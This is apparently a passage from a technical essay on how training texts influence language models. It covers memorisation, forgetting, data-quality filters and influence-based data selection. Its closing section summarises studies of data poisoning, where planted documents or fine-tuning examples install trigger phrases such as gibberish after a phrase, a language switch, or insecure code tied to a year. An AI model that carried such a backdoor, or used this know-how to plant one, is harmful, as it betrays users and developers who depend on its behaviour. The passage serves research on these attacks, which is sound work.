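The dog and fish data had 2,048 features but only 1,800 images, and the model relied on a penalty for large parameters. With a strong penalty, the ordinary and rescaled estimates agreed, because the penalty reduces the model's effective degrees of freedom, which equal the sum of the leverages. In a direction where the data's curvature is $s$ and the penalty's strength is $\lambda$, the model has only $s/(s+\lambda)$ of a free parameter. If two directions have curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and the penalty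 is 1, they contribute 0.91 and 0.09, so a model with two parameters has one effective degree of freedom, and its leverages add up to 1 instead of 2. A strong penalty makes every leverage $h$ small, which keeps the correction $1/(1-h)$ close to 1.

### From regression to language models

In regression, average self-influence depends on capacity relative to the amount of data. If language models behaved the same way, the effect of a training text on its own prediction would rise with model size on a fixed corpus, fall as the corpus grew at a fixed model size, and stay about the same if both grew in proportion.

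There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to language models. It is unclear whether to compare parameters with texts or with tokens. The largest model of Chang and colleagues has about 22 parameters per text but only one per 20 tokens, and its effective degrees of freedom are unknown. A language model also learns its own features, whereas a regression takes them as given. A larger model might learn general patterns that let it predict a text without training on it, so removing that text from training would matter less.

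Unlike in least squares, the order of the data also matters in language model training. A model often sees each text once and then trains on billions of other tokens, which can overwrite what it learned. Finally, each leverage on the diagonal of $P$ measures only how much an observation affects its own prediction, so the sum of the leverages doesn't measure how much a text affects other outputs.

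### Training with and without a text

For a language model, the closest equivalent of the shift $he/(1-h)$ is counterfactual memorisation, which is the difference in performance on a text between models trained with and without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) note in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that this is the text's influence on itself. They measure performance as the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct.

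"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" estimates how much models memorise each document without retraining for every one. It uses 400 models, each trained on a different random quarter of a set of about 2.1 million documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. A document's memorisation is estimated as the difference between the two groups' average performance on it. The paper applies this method to three corpora. Memorisation rankings from separate groups of 192 models agreed closely, so 400 models seems to be enough.

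One news report written in capital letters scored 0.65, which means training on it raised accuracy on its tokens by 65 percentage points. An automatically generated notice about stock options scored 0.04, because many other notices follow the same template. Tables and foreign-language passages also tended to score high.

All the models had about 112 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't compare sizes, but its results suggest that a larger model could memorise either more or less. The hardest documents had low scores because even the models that trained on them predicted them badly. A larger model might learn these documents, which would raise their scores. But many easy documents had low scores because models predicted them well without training on them. A larger model would probably predict more documents well in this way, which would lower their scores. Zhang and colleagues trained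 each model for 60 passes through its data, and memorisation grew with the number of passes, so their scores are likely to be much higher than in ordinary pretraining.

### Larger models on the same corpus

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate average memorisation from the saved checkpoints of a single training run, using the difference-in-differences method from economics. Suppose the average log-probability of a group of texts rises from −5,000 to −4,900 while the model trains on them, and that of texts outside the training data rises from −5,100 to −5,040 over the same period. General improvement would account for 60 points of the first group's 100-point rise, so the remaining 40 is memorisation. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither.

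Lesci and colleagues applied the method to eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The analysis covers the models' first pass through that data. The researchers evaluated about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out sequences at 96 points in each run.

Memorisation, meaning how much training on a text changes the model's predictions of that text, was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models. The smallest model showed no statistically significant memorisation that persisted after the checkpoint at which it was first measured. By contrast, Nishida and colleagues found that average contributions to the final parameters tended to fall with size in the same model family.

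The pattern of memorisation across training was similar enough between sizes that the 410-million-parameter model's pattern predicted the 12-billion-parameter model's well. The two smallest models predicted it less well, possibly because their training was unstable. However, a correlation between patterns doesn't show how much stronger memorisation is in the larger model, just as correlated losses don't show the relative size of a data effect.

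In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of model size by training models from scratch. They inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data and kept 10,000 other questions out. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures how much training on the questions helped the model answer them. With 7 billion training tokens and four copies of each inserted question, the difference was 5 percentage points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion.

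Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to 8 billion parameters in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer possible counts for the smaller collections. The items that appear 0 times serve as a control group within the same model.

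On the 500-billion-token corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies of a text. This result is especially useful because which texts appeared, and how often, was random. In an ordinary corpus, a repeated text may also be simple, so it's hard to tell whether repetition or simplicity made the model memorise it.

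Memorisation also rises with size in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports memorisation rates of 12.2% for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and 21.8% for one with 12 billion. A training penalty based on n-grams, or short runs of tokens, cut these rates to 3.6% and 6.5%. The larger model with the penalty memorised less than the smaller one without it, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much a model memorises.

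### Larger corpora and forgetting

Enlarging the corpus has the opposite effect. Wei and colleagues inserted the same items into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, where they made up 0.08% and 0.016% of the total. For a given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every task than the one trained on the smaller.

Bordt and colleagues found that the effect can disappear as the training corpus grows. For a 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the number of tokens recommended by the Chinchilla rule (about 20 per parameter), 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the recommended number, they could no longer distinguish the gain from zero. The decline may not be steady, because a model of the same size trained on exactly the recommended number gained only 14.7 points.

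The main reason seems to be forgetting. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only during a short stretch near the start of training. After the model had trained on five times the recommended number of tokens of fresh text without any of the questions, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off before the effect had disappeared.

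Larger models forget too, but more slowly. Bordt and colleagues inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. OLMo-1B followed nearly the same forgetting curve, but OLMo-7B needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget as much. OLMo-7B also has 5.9 times as many parameters, so these two models fit the idea that capacity relative to data is what matters.

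Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. With a learning rate $\gamma_i$ at step $i$ and a decay setting $\lambda$, the update from step $t_1$ keeps only a fraction

$$\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

of its original size by step $t_2$. If the learning rate is 0.0003 and the decay setting is 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments of Bordt and colleagues, models forgot the questions even faster than this. They estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These are rough estimates. Early data can still affect a model by changing the path that training takes afterwards, and the experiments covered only benchmark questions, which models may forget faster than unusual strings such as passwords.

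Controlled experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Bordt and colleagues both show that the effect of a text depends on when the model sees it in training, but they disagree about which timing has the strongest effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, their 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them by the end. When they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread them over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training. The experiments differ in their texts, model sizes and definitions of timing, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

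### The number of copies

More copies increased memorisation in both of these experiments. For a 350-million-parameter model trained on 7 billion tokens, Bordt and colleagues report gains of 11, 25 and 51 points for 4, 12 and 144 copies. But Zhang and colleagues found that documents with more near-duplicates had lower counterfactual memorisation, with a correlation of −0.39 among the roughly 38,000 documents in their news corpus that had at least one near-duplicate.

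The results are compatible because the experiments make different changes to the data. Bordt and colleagues compare a model trained on all the copies with one trained on none. Zhang and colleagues leave out one document, but its near-duplicates often remain in the training data, as in the earlier example of an obscure fact stated in two copies.

### Bits per parameter

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's total capacity to memorise, which none of these experiments does. It counts how many fewer bits the trained model needs to compress a text than a reference model that captures general patterns. Without the reference model, the measure would count ordinary knowledge of language as memorisation.

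To find the most a model can memorise, they trained small transformers on random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. As they added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing each parameter with twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

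Their model with 6.86 million parameters memorised about 25.1 million bits, which would be enough for about 35,700 complete sequences. When a model is full, its average memorisation per sequence is its capacity divided by the number of training sequences, just as mean leverage in regression is the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. A full model with this capacity would average 251 bits per sequence if trained on 100,000 sequences and 25 bits if trained on a million.

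On real text, Morris and colleagues likewise found that memorisation per sequence rises with parameter count and falls with dataset size. Models began to generalise better once the dataset exceeded their capacity. With a large enough deduplicated dataset, the researchers could extract training texts no more often than texts the model had never seen.

Other studies have found capacities below 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits using made-up facts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two figures as the ends of a rough range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of transformers and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, though total memorisation still grew roughly linearly with parameter count. Parameter count may therefore be a good guide to storage within one family of models,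 but models of the same size from different families could differ more than fourfold in how much they store.

Measured memorisation also depends on training time and on how memorisation is defined. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures storage in adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a finished model and trained separately. The highest measurement on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.00 bits per parameter, and the paper treats its estimates as lower bounds. For some other models, the measurement on the largest dataset was zero, even though training had made random sequences easier to predict. The measure counts only sequences that the model compresses below 704 bits, and none had reached that threshold yet.

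### Growing the model and the corpus together

If capacity relative to data determined memorisation, scaling parameters and tokens by the same factor should leave it unchanged. Bordt and colleagues trained four models with about 20 tokens per parameter each. The gains below are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between inserted and unseen questions:

| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | Gain from 4 copies | Gain from 12 copies | Gain from 144 copies |
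|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

With four copies, the gain nearly triples between the first and third models, then levels off. This increase is larger than the ratio predicts, even though four copies make up a much smaller share of a larger corpus. With 144 copies, the gain falls, but only because every model answers 95–96% of the inserted questions correctly and the larger models do better on unseen questions. The experiment would therefore support opposite conclusions about size depending on the number of copies.

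Morris and colleagues found that membership inference, which means guessing from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data, gave similar scores on small and large models when the corpus grew in proportion to the model. They compared models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters at three matched ratios of training examples to parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the smaller model's scores were 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98, and the larger model's were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. At each model size, the scores varied widely with the size of the corpus.

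Morris and colleagues predict that this test will fail for an average text at the higher ratio of data to parameters typical of current models. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, cites similar failures on Pythia and concludes that most sequences in large training runs leave no detectable trace. A text may still have some effect. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, even one copy of each test question raised accuracy on three benchmarks. An average over many randomly inserted questions can reveal an effect too small to detect for any single question.

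### Effects on other outputs

All these results concern what a model does with the inserted text itself. Developers who want to steer a model with training data usually care about how the data affects other outputs, and the evidence for that influence is much weaker.

Zhang and colleagues used their 400 models to estimate how each training document affects predictions for documents outside the training data. For most of the predicted documents, each training document had an effect close to zero. The largest effects came from training documents almost identical to the one being predicted. For example, two documents differed only in the first letters of their web addresses, and training on one raised accuracy on the other by 38 percentage points. Training on a different report of the same event had a smaller effect.

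Only documents with fairly high memorisation scores had a large effect on other documents, but the maximum effect dropped for scores above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these highly memorised documents were badly formatted texts with little information that would help predict anything else.

In the Hubble experiments, learning the answers to test questions mostly didn't help models answer new questions from the same test. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, it made them worse at unseen questions. When the researchers changed the format of the memorised questions, the models were less accurate on them than on questions they had never seen.

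Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases recovered personal details more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. But training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, didn't help the model answer the original questions.

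## How the quality of the corpus affects influence

The claim that influence grows with data quality can mean that good texts have more influence than poor texts in the same corpus, or that texts in a good corpus have more influence on average than texts in a poor one. Suppose a tenth of the texts in a corpus are good and score 5 each for influence, while the rest score 1, for an average of 1.4. A developer replaces the poor texts with the same number of good ones. The good texts now share much of their content, so each scores only 1, and the average falls to 1.0. In this example, the claim is true in the first sense for the original corpus but false in the second.

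### Four tests of quality

One way developers judge quality is to train a small classifier to distinguish trusted texts from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble the trusted texts. The result depends heavily on which texts the developer trusts. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier behind the DCLM corpus learned from synthetic instructions for AI assistants and popular answers in a Reddit forum for simple explanations. It therefore favours questions and answers over encyclopaedic prose.

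Deduplication targets repetition by removing copies and near-copies. A perplexity filter discards texts that a reference model predicts badly. The most direct test of quality is benchmark gain, which is whether a model trained on the data does better on a set of tasks.

These tests can give different results for the same text. Deduplication would keep a table of boiling points that appears on only one website, because it has no copies. A perplexity filter would probably discard the table because its figures are hard to predict, and a classifier that selects questions and answers would probably discard it too. But training on the table could raise a model's score on a chemistry test.

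The same disagreement appears in real corpora. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with increasing strictness. For four of their five trusted sets, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. But for every trusted set except ARC-Easy, filtering beyond some point made the models worse at predicting the trusted texts. With two of the sets, the strictest filters left the models worse at this than no filtering.

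This happens because an ideal classifier scores a text $x$ by

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where the two $p$s are the text's probabilities in the trusted set and on the web. The score depends only on the ratio between them. If one kind of text is twice as common in the trusted set as on the web and another is ten times as common, the classifier prefers the second kind, even if it makes up less of the trusted set. Strict filtering therefore selects texts that are unlike the ordinary web, and these resemble only part of the trusted set. When Nait Saada and colleagues split one trusted set into ten parts by classifier score, stricter filtering improved the models' predictions of the top part but made their predictions of the bottom part much worse.

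Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a more demanding test. If one corpus is cleaner than another, a model trained on it should predict dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. Corpora that they mixed from clean and dirty documents passed this test, but classifier-filtered ones didn't. They conclude that classifiers of this kind mostly pick up style and subject matter. If influence rises with a classifier's score, it may therefore be rising with resemblance to the trusted set.

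### High scores for mislabelled and odd texts

Bad data can have very high influence scores, especially self-influence scores. The formula for self-influence, $\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, contains the training gradient twice, so a text that the model predicts badly gets a large score. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Lima" a probability of 0.0001. The gradient of the loss with respect to the completion's logit has size 0.05 for the true sentence and almost 1 for the false one. If everything else is equal, the false sentence has about 400 times the self-influence.

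A text can also have a high influence score because it is unusual. A page of garbled characters, for example, may depend on directions in the parameters that few other texts constrain. In the regression formula $he/(1-h)$, a mislabelled example has a large residual $e$, while an unusual one has a high leverage $h$. An observation with a leverage of 0.1 and a residual of 1 shifts its own prediction by 0.11. Raising only the residual to 5 increases the shift to 0.56, while raising only the leverage to 0.5 increases it to 1.0.

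When only one text in the corpus states a true but obscure fact, the model may predict that text badly, and few other texts bear on it. The text can therefore have high self-influence, as an error can, so self-influence alone can't distinguish the two.

Self-influence may not even be a reliable way to find errors. Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, cite several earlier studies that used such scores to find mislabelled data, including the one by Garima and colleagues. They then tested a 29-million-parameter model that classifies how two sentences relate. After they randomly corrupted 30% of the labels, the examples with the highest self-influence were no more likely to be mislabelled than randomly selected ones. Removing the top 5–10% still raised accuracy slightly, so some of these examples were apparently harmful for other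 reasons.

### Selecting texts by influence

Self-influence doesn't show whether a text helps the model with anything else. To choose training data, researchers instead measure each text's influence on a set of queries and keep the texts that help most. If this selects better training data than a quality filter does, influence captures something about useful data that the filter misses.

In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong tested this on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens from the web corpus C4. Every 10,000 steps, they ran something close to a tail-patch test on the current model, measuring how much training on a single text lowered the model's loss on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. Probing every text would take too much compute, so they probed a sample of about 160,000 over the whole run. They trained a small model to predict the results from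 the text alone, then used its predictions to choose a fifth of the candidate texts for the next 10,000 steps. The choice was partly random, to keep the data diverse.

The table gives average accuracy on nine tests:

| How the texts were chosen | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 44.3% | 46.3% |
| Removal of texts with nearly the same meaning | 45.2% | 47.1% |
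| Ratings of educational value | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| Predicted influence (MATES) | 45.8% | 47.5% |

Selection by influence beat the best quality filter by 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.4 points for the larger. These gains are small compared with the likely error. If the tests are independent, the standard errors that Yu and colleagues report for each test imply an error of about half a point in each average. The gains over random selection, 1.3 and 1.1 points, are more convincing. With selection by influence, the larger model matched the results of random selection using only 43% of the computation, including the computation spent on choosing the texts.

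In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods for selecting training texts from the web corpus FineWeb. They took a 1-billion-parameter model after 10,000 and after 30,000 training steps and trained it for 200 more steps on the texts each method chose. Starting from 10,000 steps, the model averaged 47.76% on seven tests with texts chosen by MATES, 47.73% with texts chosen by a classifier for educational value, and 46.73% with randomly chosen texts. Starting from 30,000 steps, it averaged 50.63% with the classifier, 50.13% with MATES and 49.83% with random selection. Ranking texts by the similarity of their gradients took 11 times as much computation as random selection and did no better than keyword search when training started from 30,000 steps.

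So the advantage over quality filters didn't carry over to this comparison. The 200-step runs may have been too short to show it, since Jiao and colleagues suggest that methods which adapt to the model could gain more over a long run. The query may also matter, because the influence methods chose texts that help with LAMBADA, but several of the tests were science questions, which an educational classifier might suit better. The amount of randomness in the selection also affected the results, and a poor setting could make influence-based selection worse than random selection.

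*Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) reports a larger gain from estimating the influence of groups of texts. Two texts may each help a model a lot but teach it the same thing, so adding up their individual scores overstates their combined effect. Models trained on data selected with the paper's method scored 10% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the standard filtered DCLM corpus, and 5% higher than models trained on texts selected by individual influence.

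Influence scores can also identify texts that make a model worse, even in a corpus that developers have already cleaned. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 small on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile. During training, they calculated how much each text raised or lowered the loss on held-out text. About 16% of the texts had a negative score, meaning they made predictions on the held-out text worse. When the researchers retrained the model without these texts, it reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

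Many of these texts were noisy, but others may have scored badly only because they covered different subjects from the held-out texts. A negative score therefore isn't proof of poor quality.

### Useful texts change during training

A quality filter gives a text the same score throughout training, but the text's measured influence can change a lot. In Yu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation between texts' influence at 10,000 steps and at 40,000 steps was only 0.32. Between 30,000 and 40,000 steps, it was 0.62.

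Among 80,000 sampled texts, a Wikipedia passage about an American football game ranked second at 20,000 steps but only about 23,000th at 30,000. A rambling page about forklift training, which many people would probably consider the worse text, rose from about 6,000th at 10,000 steps to second by 40,000.

Code models behave similarly. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code. The kinds of code that helped it most changed during training before settling, and they differed between programming tasks. The most helpful samples were quite different from those that perplexity filters or language-model ratings would select. Training on high-influence code improved the model, but small models were poor at predicting which code would have high influence. This is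 a problem for methods like MATES, which depend on such predictions.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest one reason for these changes. When the query was a mathematical text, general web pages helped the model during the first few steps, probably by teaching it basic language. They soon became harmful, and later their effect approached zero. In most of the larger Pythia models, the contribution of difficult texts also changed over time, peaking in the middle of training.

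*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues from such findings that developers should work out which properties made texts influential and test those properties on new corpora, rather than simply give the most weight to texts that were influential in the past. An influential text may have taught the model something it no longer needs to learn, while a text with little effect so far may become useful once the model has learned the prerequisites. Matlin and colleagues present no new experiments, but they say their position would be refuted if selection rules found through attribution didn't beat perplexity filters and classifiers at the same total computation, including the computation used to find the rules.

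Whether quality filters help depends on the setting. For models with 125 million to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing texts by their similarity to a reference corpus did no better than choosing at random. In runs with up to 7–9 billion parameters, models trained on unfiltered text overtook those trained on filtered text once the filtered corpus ran out and had to be repeated. The direct comparisons of MATES with quality filters stop at 1 billion parameters, so they don't show whether selecting texts by influence would work better than filtering in current large models.

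### Average influence in a better corpus

Whether a better corpus has more influential texts on average depends partly on how the scores add up. Wang and colleagues base their scores on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. A text's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it lowers the loss on the query, taken over every order in which the texts in a batch could be added one at a time. Summed over all texts and all of training, these values equal the total fall in loss, much as ideal TracIn scores do.

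If a "better corpus" means one that trains a model to a lower final loss than another corpus of the same size, from the same starting loss, then its texts must have a higher average score. Finding this in an experiment would therefore reveal nothing new about the data.

The leave-one-out effect has no such rule, and it is very sensitive to duplicates. Suppose the loss on a query is $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$, the model's one parameter starts at $\theta=0$, and each copy of a text in a batch adds 0.5 to it. Two copies lower the loss from 0.5 to 0, while one copy lowers it from 0.5 to 0.125. The scores for each copy are then:

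| Measure | Two copies in the batch | One copy in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Product of gradients, as in TracIn | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Removing the duplicate triples the leave-one-out effect of the remaining copy and raises its Shapley value by half, although the model learns less from the batch. The product of gradients doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the other copy. The more precise version of Wang and colleagues' score corrects for this by dividing the credit among similar texts in a batch.

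The match between corpus and query can have an equally large effect. In the 410-million-parameter model of Yu and colleagues, 46% of the probed texts had a positive influence on LAMBADA, 15% on ARC-Easy in multiple-choice form, and 28% on ARC-Easy when the model had to write out the answers. The model and the corpus were the same each time. Whether a corpus of stories looks more influential than a corpus of textbooks could therefore depend on the query.

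### Stated confidence in OLMo models

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, compared influence scores between several versions of OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. They asked each model a factual question and then asked how likely its answer was to be correct. They wanted to know whether the stated probability depended more on training texts about the question's subject or on texts that merely contain expressions of confidence.

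For each question, they used keyword search to find ten texts related to the question and answer and ten related to the request for a probability. They searched the pretraining data separately from the data used in post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They scored each text by the cosine between its gradient and the gradient of the full exchange.

They then compared every subject text with every confidence text. In the table, a ratio above 1 means that the subject text had the higher score more often:

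| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The top scores also varied between models. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, the top texts for the two 7-billion-parameter models were relevant pretraining texts with scores above 0.2. For OLMo2-13B, the top post-training text was irrelevant and scored 0.029.

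These differences can't be attributed to the quality of the pretraining corpora. Xia and colleagues list the same pretraining corpus, Dolma v1.7, for all the OLMo models and searched a single index of it. If the list is correct, the models don't differ in their pretraining corpus. If some of them trained on other texts, the search covered texts that those models may never have seen.

The two 7-billion-parameter models have almost the same ratio for pretraining texts. Their ratios differ mainly for post-training texts, where their data differ too. The post-training sets may differ in quality, but they also differ in subject and training method. The later stages of post-training raised the ratio in OLMo-7B but not in the two OLMo2 models. OLMo2-13B is also larger, so its low ratio could come from its size.

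Xia and colleagues didn't control for the number of tokens each model had seen or for duplicates, which can take up several of the ten results of a keyword search. Their scores are cosines, so they can't show that one model's data had a larger effect than another's. Even within one model, which kind of text scored higher depended on how they summarised the scores. For OLMo2-13B, the highest-scoring text was usually about confidence, but the ten subject texts had a higher average score than the ten confidence texts.

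### A controlled comparison of corpora

None of these experiments compares the influence of texts in two corpora that differ only in quality. MATES and DATE-LM compare the accuracy of the resulting models. The OLMo models differ in size and post-training, and the Mamba comparison with SlimPajama changed both the corpus and the number of tokens.

A controlled experiment could start from one large, deduplicated pool of web text. Researchers would draw one corpus from it at random and another with a quality filter, then cut both into texts of the same length. They would train several models on each corpus, all with the same size, design, number of training tokens and learning-rate schedule, and no post-training.

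They would also insert the same extra texts, some rated good by the filter and some rated poor, into randomly chosen runs on both corpora. Wei and colleagues used random insertion to measure memorisation, and the same method would work for effects on other queries. The researchers could compare runs with and without a group of inserted texts to measure the group's actual effect, then check the influence scores against it. Some queries should resemble the filtered corpus, some the random one and some neither.

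Filtering changes both which texts are in a corpus and which other texts surround each one, so the inserted texts are needed to separate the two effects. Suppose that removing 1% of a corpus's own texts lowers the average log-probability of the queries by 0.03 for the filtered corpus and 0.02 for the random one. The filtered texts then have more influence on average. Suppose also that the inserted texts raise the log-probability by 0.01 in the filtered corpus and 0.02 in the random one. A given text then has less influence in the better corpus, probably because the other texts already cover much of what it contains. The higher average would come from the content of the filtered texts, despite this overlap.

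A second version that leaves the duplicates in would show how much of any difference is due to deduplication. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether quality matters more in larger models. Matlin and colleagues name three open testbeds for comparing data selection methods, DataComp-LM, DATE-LM and DataDecide, which could be a starting point. Most of the compute would go to repeated training runs, which are needed because the effect of a small group of texts can easily be smaller than the difference between two runs on the same data.

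## Whether larger models are easier to steer with data

A developer who adds texts to a model's training data usually wants a particular change, such as more refusals of harmful requests. Some scaling studies conclude that larger models are easier to change with data, while others conclude that they are harder to change. The studies disagree partly because the word "steer" refers to several properties.

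### Sensitivity, steerability and persistence

*Sensitivity* is how much a small change in the training data changes a model's output, in any direction. *Steerability*, or controllability with training data as the inputs, is how reliably a developer can use data to change the output as intended without causing unwanted changes elsewhere. *Persistence* is how much of the change remains after further training.

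Suppose models A and B each refuse 40% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. A developer trains both on the same 100 examples of refusals. A now refuses 60% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while B refuses 95% of both. B is far more sensitive but less steerable, because the developer can't get the extra refusals of harmful requests without making B refuse nearly all harmless ones too. Both models then train on 10,000 unrelated examples. A still refuses 58% of harmful requests, while B falls back to 45%, so the change in A was also more persistent.

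An influence score is closest to a measure of sensitivity. Its sign shows the direction of the effect, but the score doesn't measure side effects on other outputs or what happens in later training.

### Planted documents in pretraining

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to teach a model an unwanted behaviour, in this case writing gibberish after a certain phrase and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They varied the number of planted documents, the size of the corpus and the random seed.

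Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 planted documents, but the researchers saw no success with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model needed about the same number of documents as the smaller one, but a share of the corpus about 22 times smaller, so whether it was easier to steer depends on which measure is used.

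The number of planted documents needed could stay constant across model sizes because two effects cancel out, with larger models learning more from each document and larger corpora diluting it. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual number of tokens. The results were similar, so both effects seem to be small over this range. They tested only three quantities of planted documents (100, 250 and 500), so the minimum could still differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. However, the behaviour appeared at similar points in training at every size, especially with 500 documents, which makes a large difference less likely.

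The number may not stay constant for models trained much longer. The questions that Bordt and colleagues inserted no longer had an effect by 15 times the recommended number of training tokens. Souly and colleagues trained their models on at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data. Similar phrases didn't trigger the switch, so the planted data steered the model precisely. At least 1,700 further training steps on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed the data. The experiment covered only one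 model size, so it doesn't show whether such changes last longer in larger models.

### Harmful examples in fine-tuning

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of harmful examples also mattered more than their share of the data. For a given number of harmful examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the outcome for the Llama model.

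Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared more model sizes. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. They scored each model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning. The table shows how much more of each behaviour a model learned in five passes through the data than a model in the same series with a tenth as many parameters. The increases are computed from the published slopes, assuming natural logarithms.

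| Behaviour | Increase in score for ten times the parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostility towards a politician | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | 0.06 | 0.129 |

On average, larger models learned harmful behaviour faster, although the evidence for insecure code is weak. The trend for harmful requests may partly reflect ability, because the score rises when an answer is specific and convincing. A large model could therefore score higher than a small one that is equally willing to comply. Bowen and colleagues also used one learning rate for all the open models, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

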